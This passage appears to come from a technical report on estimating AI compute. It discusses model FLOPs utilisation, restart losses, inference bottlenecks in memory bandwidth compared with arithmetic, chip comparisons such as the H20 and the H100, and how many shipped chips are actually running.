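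### Other figures called utilisation

Hardware FLOPs utilisation counts every operation the chips execute, including repeated ones. When memory runs short, training software discards intermediate results and recalculates them during the backward pass. Recalculating everything adds a second forward pass, so the chips do four units of work when training requires only three. Hardware utilisation is then a third higher than MFU, although training is no faster.

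MFU and hardware utilisation are easy to confuse. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes an image and video model that trained on 256 Nvidia GB200s with a reported MFU of 26%, while counters on the chips showed 34%. When the engineers included the recalculation, the reported figure rose to 33%. By the PaLM paper's definition, 26% was the correct MFU and 33% was the hardware utilisation, though Pedersen and colleagues treat the 26% as a miscalculation.

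The "GPU utilisation" on a monitoring screen is a much weaker measure. In Nvidia's standard tool, it shows only whether at least one program was running on the chip during the last short interval. In the blog post *Day 1｜GPU 很忙？*, the engineer richhuang7420 (2026) points out that a GPU can show 100% for a minute without processing any tokens. Training with heavy communication often shows nearly 100% while only 10–20% of the chip's computing units are active. A company's claim that its GPUs are "95% utilised" may therefore be useful evidence that they have jobs, but it shouldn't be used as U in the formula.

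### What developers report

The highest recent figures come from benchmarks. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, analysed runs on Nvidia's own H100 cluster with Nvidia's software. Training Llama 3 405B on up to 2,304 chips reached about 54% of peak speed at 16-bit precision and 43% at 8-bit precision. Few customers are likely to do better with the same chips.

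Full training runs of MoE models have reached a lower share of peak speed. Beam averaged 18%, including the slow periods after restarts. Huawei reported 30% on about 6,000 Ascend chips in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), up from 18.9% on 4,000 before its engineers optimised the software. In *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei reported a further 35% relative improvement when training a smaller model.

The Ascend's disputed rating also affects its MFU. If Huawei used 910Bs and divided by the most common 16-bit rating, 320 trillion FLOP/s, then the 30% MFU corresponds to 96 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That speed would be 34% of the lowest published rating and 24% of the highest. An analyst who multiplies 30% by a rating other than the one Huawei used will get the wrong speed.

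Smaller teams reach a lower share of peak speed on good hardware. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports median MFUs of 18.7–20.7% for Turkish legal models trained on H100s at a Spanish supercomputing centre. The fastest training phase processed 7.35 million tokens a second on 400 chips with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The simple formula gives 19% for that phase, so the reported values look right.

| Year | Training run | Chips | Format | MFU | Source |
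|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 16-bit | 21% steady, 18% average | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| 2026 | Turkish legal model, 1.7B | 400 H100s | 16-bit | 20–21% | *Mecellem Models* |
| 2025 | Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Ascends | 16-bit (assumed) | 30% | *Pangu Ultra MoE* |
| 2025 | Llama 3 405B benchmark | 576–2,304 H100s | 16-bit | 54% | Patel and Nishball |
| 2025 | Llama 3 405B benchmark | 576–2,304 H100s | 8-bit | 43% | Patel and Nishball |

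Older reports generally give higher figures, and most are of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. *MLSYSIM* (2026) gives 38–43% for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. *MegaScale* (2024), from ByteDance, reports 55.2% on 12,288 Nvidia GPUs from the generation before the H100. Google's PaLM reached about 46% on TPU v4 chips, which is still the best-known figure for a TPU.

All of these figures come from runs that someone chose to write up, and measurements across whole fleets are much lower. Pedersen and colleagues found an average MFU of 25% across 608 jobs that an Nvidia research group ran on H100s in the late summer of 2025. Over a separate two-week period, training on several of Nvidia's internal clusters averaged about 20%, well below the 35–50% that the company considers healthy. Nvidia later measured 17.2% for general language-model training and 30–40% for the best-tuned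 runs, using data from 54.8 million GPU-hours. These measurements came from counters on the chips, so the true MFU was probably a little lower.

Nvidia's engineers are well placed to get the most from Nvidia's chips, so most customers probably don't do much better. The Information reported that xAI's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) had recently been around 11% across some 500,000 GPUs, according to a person who saw an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low, but said most competitors struggled to get past 40%. The 11% may partly reflect chips sitting idle while researchers decide what to run next. If so, multiplying it by a separate estimate of the share of chips in operation would count the idle chips twice.

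Some high figures are wrong. One of the jobs with the highest reported MFU in Pedersen and colleagues' sample reported 54%, while the chips' counters showed 26%. The training software had overestimated the size of the model's experts, and the corrected MFU was 18%. Errors like this are most likely with new model designs, because someone has to update the operation count by hand.

### Where the rest of the speed goes

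Part of the shortfall occurs even on a single chip. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a large matrix multiplication continuously on an H100, its clock averaged 1,352 MHz, while the chip's 16-bit speed rating assumes 1,830 MHz. The slower clock alone limits the chip to 74% of its peak speed.

*LLMQ* (2025) reports a similar limit on Nvidia's L40S, which ran one large matrix multiplication at about 270 trillion FLOP/s, three-quarters of the advertised 362 trillion. Two consumer cards slightly exceeded their advertised speeds in the same kind of test, so the advertised figure isn't always a strict maximum.

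Operations other than matrix multiplications, such as rescaling values between layers, also lower MFU. They involve little arithmetic but move a lot of data to and from memory. Nvidia cites a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations but took only 61% of the time. The other 39% of the time adds almost nothing to MFU. Together with the 74% clock limit, this would cap MFU at 45%. Since H100 benchmarks now reach 54%, newer software must have removed some of the loss, partly by merging small operations so that less data has to move to and from memory.

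Communication between chips also slows training. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of it and they constantly exchange results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the communication overhead of one common method at 10–15% with 64 GPUs. Scattering a job randomly around a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower, because the messages have to share the same network links.

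Pipelines also leave chips idle. One group of chips handles the first layers of the model and passes its results to the next group, so the later groups have nothing to do at the start of each batch and the early groups run out of work at the end. The same guide estimates the idle time at 15–25% with four groups. Huawei reduced it from 19% to 10.5% for Pangu Ultra MoE by giving each group several smaller sets of layers and balancing the work among them.

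MoE models add another kind of traffic between chips. At every MoE layer, in both the forward and backward passes, each token has to travel to its experts, which are often on other chips, and the results have to come back. Nvidia explains that the small delays add up until the chips can no longer overlap them with computation. Some experts also receive more tokens than others, so some chips are overloaded while others wait. Huawei moved experts between chips during training to even out the load, which raised MFU by 10% in relative terms. Because an MoE model does less arithmetic per token, this overhead takes a larger share of the time, which helps explain why Beam and Pangu rank below Llama 3.

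Software greatly affects utilisation on the same hardware. In Patel and Nishball's benchmarks, software updates alone raised the 16-bit MFU for training a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s from 34% to 54% during 2024. In one of Pedersen and colleagues' cases, removing a debugging option that had been left on raised the utilisation of 256 H100s by a factor of 2.5.

### Cluster size and sequence length

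Adding chips lowers MFU most when the batch, the amount of text processed between updates to the model, stays the same size. Each chip then has less arithmetic to do between exchanges of data. ByteDance kept the batch fixed while expanding from 3,072 to 12,288 GPUs, and MFU fell from 59.1% to 55.2%.

When the batch grows with the cluster, speed per chip can fall very little. Patel and Nishball found almost no change for Llama 3 405B between 576 and 2,304 H100s. For the smaller Llama 3 70B, going from 64 to 2,048 chips lowered the 16-bit MFU from 54.5% to 53.7% and the 8-bit MFU from 38.1% to 35.5%. Nvidia's main training software kept 98.5% of its speed per chip when going from 256 to 1,024 GB300s.

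The number of GPUs in a job is a poor guide to its MFU. In the sample of 608 jobs, those with 1,024 GPUs averaged 35%, those with 1,536 averaged 12%, and those with 2,944 averaged 24%. The model and the team's skill evidently mattered more than the number of chips.

Longer sequences usually lower MFU, because developers have to divide the text among chips, which then exchange more data. Llama 3's MFU fell from 41% to 38% when Meta increased the sequence length from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Beam's MFU fell much further, from 21% to a median of 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Some of Beam's decline may be due to Reflection leaving attention out of its operation count, since attention was only about 2% of the work in the main stage but takes a larger share as the text gets longer.

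### Dividing by the right peak

An MFU is only meaningful together with the peak used to calculate it. For example, an H100 that does 800 trillion operations a second in 8-bit training has an MFU of 40% if calculated from its 8-bit peak, but 81% if calculated from its 16-bit peak.

In the Llama 3 405B benchmarks, switching from 16 bits to 8 lowered the MFU from 54% to 43% but raised the speed per chip from about 530 to 850 trillion operations a second. Training was 1.6 times as fast at 8 bits despite the lower MFU, so MFU alone is not enough to compare training speeds at different precisions.

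*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) appears to make the error of combining a 16-bit MFU with an 8-bit peak speed. To estimate how many GPUs Brazil or Mexico would need to train a language model, it applies an MFU of 55.2% to an H100 peak of 2,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is the 8-bit rating. That implies 1,100 trillion FLOP/s per chip, more than an H100's theoretical peak at 16 bits. ByteDance reached 55.2% with older chips and 16-bit arithmetic. At the 43% MFU from the 8-bit benchmark, the study's lowest requirement would rise from about 350 H100s to about 450.

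Achieved speeds can also be ambiguous, because the percentage of peak depends on which numerical precision is used for the peak. In July 2026, Nvidia announced a record of 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GB300 for training DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. That is 66% of the chip's 16-bit peak, 33% of its 8-bit peak and 11% of its 4-bit peak. The 33% figure is the most plausible for a mixture-of-experts model in late-2020s software, but the 1,648 trillion is more useful than any of the percentages for estimating delivered compute.

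Some researchers deliberately divide training speed by the chip's 16-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does this for training with 4-bit numbers, and warns that the result measures effective training speed rather than how fully the 4-bit circuits are used. Analysts can use such a figure as long as they multiply it by the same 16-bit peak.

Many runs now mix formats, and a mixed run needs a mixed peak. Pedersen and colleagues calculate it as:

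Effective peak = total operations ÷ (sum, over all formats, of operations in that format ÷ peak in that format)

If a GB200 does half its operations at 16 bits, with a peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second, and half at 8 bits, with a peak of 5,000 trillion, its effective peak is about 3,300 trillion. The simple average, 3,750 trillion, is too high because the slower half takes twice as long. In a run on 6,144 GB200s, engineers sometimes switched from a mixture of formats to 16 bits alone. The training speed stayed roughly constant, but the MFU rose because its denominator, the peak speed, is lower at 16 bits.

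The peak speed used to calculate utilization can differ even within one number format. Reflection calculated its 21% utilization using a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second for its GB300s, which is the rating of a lower-power version. Halving the GB300's usual 8-bit rating gives a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion. Multiplying that higher peak by Reflection's 21% would overstate the training speed by 11%.

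The same care applies to totals in H100e, which are based on 8-bit ratings. A 16-bit MFU must be multiplied by the 16-bit rating of 989 trillion FLOP/s per H100e. Multiplying the 8-bit rating of 1,979 trillion by a 16-bit MFU of 40% gives 792 trillion, twice the correct result.

### Failures and restarts

When one chip fails, the thousands of others training the same model usually have to stop too. The run then goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since. MFU often covers only the time when training is moving forward, so the lost time needs a separate adjustment.

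Reflection measured goodput, the share of total time spent on steps that contributed to the final model. For Beam's main stage, it was 77%. The run went through 103 recoveries, about five a day. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but the chips took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had fully recovered.

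Reflection's average MFU is 18%, compared with a steady 21%, because the average includes the slow recovery. Multiplying 18% by the 77% goodput gives 14%, close to the 13% calculated from the number of tokens. Using 21% would give 16%, because it treats the slow periods as if they ran at the steady rate.

The missing 23% includes 1.7 of the 21.9 days, when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. That time is a loss for Beam, but an analyst estimating the compute of a company or country should still count it. Better software helped raise goodput from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the training steps, after engineers improved fault detection and changed how often the system saved its progress.

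Nvidia's estimate for data centres in general is similar. Cawley (2026), in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, reported that the company claims failures and restarts account for about 10% of the power used. Waiting chips draw less power than busy ones, so failures and restarts probably account for a somewhat larger share of time.

Setting aside spare chips also reduces the share of installed capacity that the main training run uses. Reflection assigned 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack to the main run and kept the other eight for lower-priority work and as replacements. The racks behind Beam's 6,144 GPUs therefore held 6,912, and an outsider who counted the racks would overestimate the number of GPUs in the main run by 12.5%.

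### A default band for training

A sensible default for training across a large, mixed set of chips is 15–40% of the dense 16-bit peak, with a central value of 25%. This range accounts for time lost to restarts within a run, but not for chips without a job, which are counted in the operating share. The range should have about an 80% chance of containing the true average, though that probability is a judgement because nobody has a representative sample of the world's training runs.

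The low end is just under Nvidia's fleet average of 17%. Beam and xAI were lower, but a whole country's training is unlikely to average that little. The high end would require an average MFU of about 45% with 90% goodput, which means typical jobs would have to run slightly better than Llama 3 did.

The central estimate could reasonably be higher, because the largest developers use a disproportionate share of the chips and have the strongest reasons to tune their software. But larger jobs weren't more efficient in Nvidia's sample. Weighting the 608 jobs by GPU count lowers the average from 25% to about 23%. Better data from the leading laboratories could justify raising the central estimate to 30% or more, but the little that has leaked from xAI suggests a lower figure.

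At the central value of 25%, each H100e delivers about 250 trillion FLOP/s of 16-bit training, with a range of roughly 150 to 400 trillion. The opening example of 100,000 H100s assumed an MFU of 40%, which suits a single well-run job. Using 25% instead reduces the chips' total computation over 90 days from 2.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Specific knowledge about the chips or the job should move the band:

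| Situation | Share of 16-bit peak, after restarts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One well-tuned run of a dense model on H100s | 35–50% | Llama 3, H100 benchmarks |
| One large MoE run on Blackwell chips | 12–35% | Beam, Nvidia's best-tuned runs |
| Large MoE runs on Ascend chips | 15–30% | Pangu Ultra MoE before and after tuning |
| A research fleet with many small jobs | 12–25% | Nvidia's internal measurements |

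Judging by the H100 benchmarks, 8-bit training should raise delivered speed by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, rather than the rated factor of two. New chips warrant a lower MFU in their first year. Nvidia's software for the GB300 became 1.5 times as fast in six months, and some of the alternatives improved by much more, so an MFU measured at launch soon goes out of date.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, fits the training band least well. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for this stage of Beam's training. For every chip that updated the model, 3.9 to 5.4 others ran it to generate attempts at the tasks. So the training band applies to only 16–20% of those chips, even though Reflection would correctly describe all of them as training Beam.

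## What changes when the chips run models instead of training them

When a chip runs a finished model, which is called inference, its memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed. Inference includes answering users' questions and powering agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. The H100e leaves memory out, so it is a worse guide to inference than to training.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

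A language model handles a request in two phases. First it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel (prefill). It stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Then it writes the answer one token at a time (decode). For every new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and that request's KV cache from memory.

The chip uses each parameter it fetches on thousands of prompt tokens during prefill, but on only one token per request during decode. During decode, its arithmetic circuits are therefore mostly idle while it fetches data.

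Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through both phases for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. It assumes a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s, 4-bit parameters, prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. For B requests at once, the times in milliseconds are:

| Phase | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
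| Writing the answers | 0.3 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 milliseconds is the time spent reading the model's parameters from memory. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes 0.868 milliseconds. A 1,000-token answer requires reading them 1,000 times.

The chips can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time. Reading the prompts for 100 requests takes 100 milliseconds of calculating and about 1 millisecond of fetching data. Writing the answers takes 30 milliseconds of calculating and 918 milliseconds of fetching data.

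### Operations per byte

Dividing a chip's peak throughput by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must do with each byte it fetches to stay fully busy:

- H100: 1,979 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes/s = about 590 operations per byte
- H20: 296 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 4 trillion bytes/s = 74 operations per byte

An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte, and each request uses it in two operations. A chip that answers one request at a time therefore does 2 operations per byte read from memory, which is 0.3% of what an H100 could do. With B simultaneous requests, it does 2B operations per byte. An H100 needs about 295 simultaneous requests to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, while an H20 needs only 37.

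The table extends the calculation to other chips. The bandwidths of the H100, H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

| Chip | 8-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 74 | 37 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 412 | 206 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8.0 | 563 | 281 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 | 295 |
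| GB300 | 5,000 | 8.0 | 625 | 313 |

These thresholds apply to a dense model with short prompts. The threshold is much higher for a mixture-of-experts model. Kimi K2.6 uses 3.2% of its parameters for any one token, but a large batch of requests uses nearly all the experts, so the chips have to read nearly all the parameters from memory. This raises the threshold about 31-fold, to roughly 9,200 requests for a group of H100s that share the model and 1,150 for a group of H20s. Long prompts also keep the chips waiting for memory, because requests share the parameters but each has its own KV cache.

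Operators can't just add requests until the chips are busy, because each user then gets a slower answer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of its newest chips, from the industry benchmark MLPerf Endpoints. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, the same type of hardware produced 48,929 tokens a second, 61 times as many, but each user got only 32 a second, and the slowest tenth of requests waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

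### MFU in serving

Inference needs only the forward pass, so the 6 in the MFU formula becomes a 2. In Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, when the rack is writing answers to 100 requests, arithmetic takes 30 of 918 milliseconds, for an MFU of 3%. With 870 requests, it takes 261 of about 1,300 milliseconds, for an MFU of 20%.

Those percentages assume that the memory runs at its rated speed. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that systems reached about 30% of rated bandwidth, a figure that also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data. It also found a further delay of about 5 milliseconds per token. With both corrections, the MFU falls to about 0.4% at 100 requests and 3% at 870.

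Software can recover part of the loss. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, which roughly triples the speed at which the large model generates answers at a given batch size. Chunked prefill uses the idle arithmetic circuits to process new prompts while the memory is busy with answers.

With both methods and enough users, Epoch AI estimates that the rack could generate 400,000 tokens a second. Each comes with eight prompt tokens, so the rack processes 3.6 million tokens a second at 64 billion operations each. That is 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 32% of its 4-bit peak, even without counting attention. This result is best treated as a ceiling, because the largest benchmark runs for this family of models used much smaller systems than a full rack.

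The MFU of serving can therefore be anywhere from below 1% to about 30%, depending largely on how much new text the model reads for each token it writes. Coding agents are unusual because their inputs are long but mostly not new. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a benchmark that replays real coding sessions, the average input is about 27,000 tokens and the median output about 150. Most of the input is left over from earlier steps and is already in the KV cache. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that more than 95% of cache lookups in their own agent benchmark succeed. If 95% of a 27,000-token input is in the cache, the model has to read only 1,350 new tokens, but it still has to fetch the stored results for all 27,000 each time it writes a token.

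Epoch AI estimates the output of the world's GB200s and GB300s at 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The second figure looks too low for agents because the calculation treats every request as new, so the model reads all 128,000 tokens for each answer.

### When an H20 matches an H100

The H20 has 15% of the H100's peak throughput but 119% of its memory bandwidth. The table compares the two chips for a dense model with 30 billion 8-bit parameters, assuming rated speeds and ignoring the KV cache.

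| Requests at once | H100, tokens per second | H20, tokens per second | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 133 | 1.19 |
| 32 | 3,600 | 4,300 | 1.19 |
| 128 | 14,300 | 4,900 | 0.35 |
| 512 | 33,000 | 4,900 | 0.15 |

The H20 writes answers faster than the H100 when handling up to about 44 requests at once. Beyond that, the H100 is faster, and once it has enough requests to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, the H20 again runs at 15% of the H100's speed. The H20 is also much slower at reading prompts, with any number of requests.

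The type of attention a model uses also affects which chip is faster. Kimi K2.6 compresses its KV cache, which saves memory traffic but roughly quadruples the arithmetic attention requires while the model writes its answer. It does about 250 operations for each byte of cache, which is more than an H20 can sustain but within an H100's limit, so the H100 would be nearly three times as fast for that part of the work. ChinaTalk's view that the H20 is arguably the better chip for serving therefore holds only for some models and numbers of users.

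A total in FLOP/s can rank two countries in the wrong order. Suppose one country has a million H20s and another has 500,000 H100s. The second has 3.3 times as much arithmetic capacity (500,000 H100e against 150,000), but the first has 2.4 times as much memory bandwidth. China's roughly 1.5 million H20s have the arithmetic capacity of 224,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 1.8 million.

### The Inference Performance Index

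Epoch AI now publishes a separate measure for serving models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip could serve, in GB300 equivalents.

According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agent workloads, although its peak 8-bit throughput is only 2.5 times as high. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack also has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server. The two use the same silicon, so nearly all of that difference comes from linking 72 chips instead of eight.

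Dividing 25 by 1.9 leaves a factor of about 13 between a B300 and an H100 in servers of the same size. Memory capacity probably explains much of this gap, which is too large for bandwidth to explain because the B300's is only 2.4 times the H100's. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 500 gigabytes, which leaves 140 for users' KV caches. Eight B300s hold about 2,300 gigabytes, which leaves 1,800, or 13 times as much. The exact match is partly a coincidence, since the ratio depends on the size of the model, but the extra memory lets a server handle far more long requests at once.

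In a second analysis, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who used FLOP/s as a stand-in would have underestimated the year's growth in agent capacity by over 40%.

The extra growth comes from a change in the chip mix and may not continue. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB300 has ten times as much agent capacity per H100e as an H100. If such chips rose from 30% to 62% of the world's 8-bit capacity and the rest were like H100s, agent capacity would grow 1.8 times as much as FLOP/s, which is about the gap Li found. Once nearly all the chips are of the new kind, the extra growth will end unless the next generation brings a similar jump.

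In an earlier analysis, from May 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.4-fold a year in arithmetic and 4.1-fold in bandwidth, and concluded that serving capacity would grow at about the same rate as arithmetic. But it assumed that every chip was a Blackwell in a 72-chip rack, so it left out the gain from moving to those racks from older chips in smaller groups.

### What benchmarks measured in 2026

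Measured gains from one chip to the next also differ widely from the gains in rated speed.

| Comparison | Ratio of peak throughput | Gain in serving | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 against GB200, GLM 5.3 | 1.5 (4-bit) | 1.17 | Per chip |
| GB300 against H200, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5 (8-bit) | Up to 15 | Per megawatt |
| GB300 against H200, Kimi K3 | 2.5 (8-bit) | Up to 80 | Per megawatt |
| Vera Rubin against GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.3 (4-bit) | Up to 30 | Per megawatt |

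The first row comes from SemiAnalysis, which measured 16,586 tokens a second per GB300 and 14,234 per GB200 when each user received 135 tokens a second. The GB300 is 50% faster than the GB200 at 4-bit arithmetic but has the same memory bandwidth. Its throughput was 17% higher, which is between the 0% gain in bandwidth and the 50% gain in arithmetic speed.

The other rows come from Nvidia, which has an interest in reporting large gains. An "up to" figure can be large because the older system may serve hardly anyone at the chosen speed. Nvidia measured the 30-fold gain at 160 tokens a second per user, and the ratio would be infinite at a speed the older chips couldn't reach.

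Memory capacity may explain the gap between 15 and 80 for the same pair of chips. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits, while Nvidia's comparison server with eight H200s holds only about 1,130 gigabytes. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would fit at 4 bits. Independent tests also show large gains on agent work. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper* reports about 20 times as many agents per megawatt in AA-AgentPerf.

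Gains are much smaller for training than for running models. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Vera Rubin delivers up to twice the performance in training and more than ten times the throughput per watt for agents.

Software and storage can matter as much as a new generation of chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimised software tripled the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program, on the same B200s. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius in which one server with eight B300s generated 3.7 times as many tokens per hour after gaining shared storage for KV caches. Without that storage, 60% of the prompt-reading was of text the system had already processed. Both results come from companies selling the improvement.

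### Whether to replace FLOP/s

FLOP/s has practical advantages. Nearly every chip has a rating, and the rating stays the same when software improves or users change their habits. A serving score for the H100 from 2023, by contrast, would be useless today, because typical models, prompts and software have all changed. FLOP/s also suits training, where large batches keep the arithmetic circuits much busier than serving does. Multiplying it by MFU and time gives a total in FLOP, the unit that legal thresholds for training runs use.

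The argument for replacing this measure is that so much of the work is now serving models. Counting a GB300 as 2.5 H100s when it can do the agent work of 25 greatly understates how many agents a company or country could run.

No single replacement works for every chip either. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of accelerator in *The xPU-athalon* and found that the best one depended on the batch size, the length of the text and the size of the model. Groq's chip keeps its data in fast on-chip memory, so a total of external memory bandwidth would leave out its main strength. In the paper's model of how chips generate answers, Groq's chip was among the best options when communication overhead between chips was ignored, but not when it was included. Running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took between 2 and 576 chips, depending on the type.

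The best compromise is to keep H100e as the main unit and report total memory bandwidth beside it. Both come from chip specifications, so adding bandwidth takes little extra work. The January 2026 US export rule on case-by-case licences already sets limits on both total processing performance and memory bandwidth. An index based on workloads is better for questions specifically about agents, as long as the estimate names the index version and the workload.

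### A band when the split is unknown

The split between training and inference is rarely public. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) takes its two-thirds figure from Positron AI, which sells inference servers, so the figure is weak evidence. Epoch AI estimates the split between research, training and inference for five leading developers, but those developers may not resemble everyone else. The categories also overlap, since most of the chips used in Beam's reinforcement learning were running the model to generate attempts.

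For comparing stocks of chips, the relevant share is the part of the work that memory limits. If w is the fraction of an H100's time that such work would take, then:

Value of an H20 in H100s = 1 ÷ ((1 − w) ÷ 0.15 + w ÷ 1.19)

The value is 0.15 at w = 0, 0.27 at w = 0.5, and 0.70 at w = 0.9. In the two-country example, the million H20s overtake the 500,000 H100s only when w exceeds about 0.8. An analyst who can't narrow w down should report that the ranking depends on it.

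The formula assumes that every H20 does the same mix of work. An operator with several kinds of chip can get more out of its H20s by using them only to generate answers and processing the prompts on faster chips. Each H20 could then be worth up to 1.19 H100s, if there is enough suitable work.

A reasonable estimate is that chips serving models deliver 3–30% of their dense 8-bit peak, with a central value of 10%. That is about 60 to 600 trillion FLOP/s per H100e, with a central value of 200 trillion. The range for training is 150 to 400 trillion, with a central value of 250 trillion. The serving range is a judgement, and its high end allows for well-filled servers that process a lot of new input text.

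If serving takes from a third to two-thirds of the operating capacity, the combined figure is about 90 to 530 trillion FLOP/s per H100e. Both ends come from the two-thirds case, where the uncertainty is greatest. The central value is about 225 trillion at an even split and moves by less than 10 trillion across the whole range of splits. But not knowing the split makes the high end about six times the low end, compared with less than three times for training alone.

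## How many shipped chips are running

Nobody publishes the operating share (S in the formula) for the world's chips, so an analyst has to estimate it from the losses at each stage of a chip's life.

### From the sale to the first job

Chip vendors record revenue when they deliver the hardware, and the customer may be a server maker rather than a cloud company. The server maker builds the chips into servers and ships them. The data centre operator then has to install the servers and connect them to power, cooling and the network.

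There is little evidence on how long shipped chips take to start running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. In May 2025, CoreWeave reported that it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Neither figure includes the time a chip spends with a server maker. Faults can also delay a whole generation of chips. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months after cloud companies had received the servers.

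Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one. The effect of a delay depends on growth. If cumulative shipments multiply by g each year and every chip takes d years to go into operation, then:

Installed share = 1 ÷ g^d

Cumulative shipments roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, a delay of one quarter between shipping and running means 24% of all chips ever shipped are not yet running, and a delay of two quarters means 42%. Epoch AI gets similar results from actual quarterly sales. Of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

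Epoch AI also estimates that 69% of Google's chips (90% interval 55–88%) and 74% of Meta's (62–91%) were running at the end of 2025. It calculated both shares using the same assumed delay and did not observe either company's share directly. Google's share is lower because its stock of chips grew faster during the year, about 3.7-fold against 2.8-fold for Meta.

Using a single delay for every chip also leaves out the variation between chips. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest start almost immediately. If shipments triple every year, 56% of all shipped chips are running. Applying the typical delay of one year to every chip would give only 33%, because it leaves out the new chips that started almost immediately.

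Customers eventually stop buying chips they can't install, so long backlogs shouldn't last. Epoch AI therefore takes healthy sales as a sign that there was no severe installation bottleneck in the recent past. This reasoning works better for 2024 than for the latest quarter, because buyers may stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply.

### What "shipped", "landed" and "deployed" cover

Companies rarely define the words they use for their chips. The safest reading is the weakest one that fits.

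| Word | What an analyst can safely count | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, ordered | Permission or intention to buy | The chips themselves |
| Sold, shipped | Chips that left the vendor | Assembly, installation, power |
| Delivered, landed | Chips that reached the customer | Installation, power |
| Deployed, online, operational | Chips installed and powered | A job |
| Rented, subscribed | Chips a customer has reserved | Actual use |

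The gap between the first two rows can be large. The US government approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in six months, but *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) points out that there is no public count of how many arrived.

Misreading a company's wording can also make an estimate too low. Amazon's "landed" Trainium2s may all have been running, since the company described them as fully subscribed. If they were, applying a 75% installed share to the 1.4 million would wrongly exclude 350,000 working chips. Epoch AI warns that its figures for both Trainium and Huawei's chips may be for either sold or deployed units, so a single installed share doesn't suit every row of its sales data.

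### The stockpile in Hong Kong

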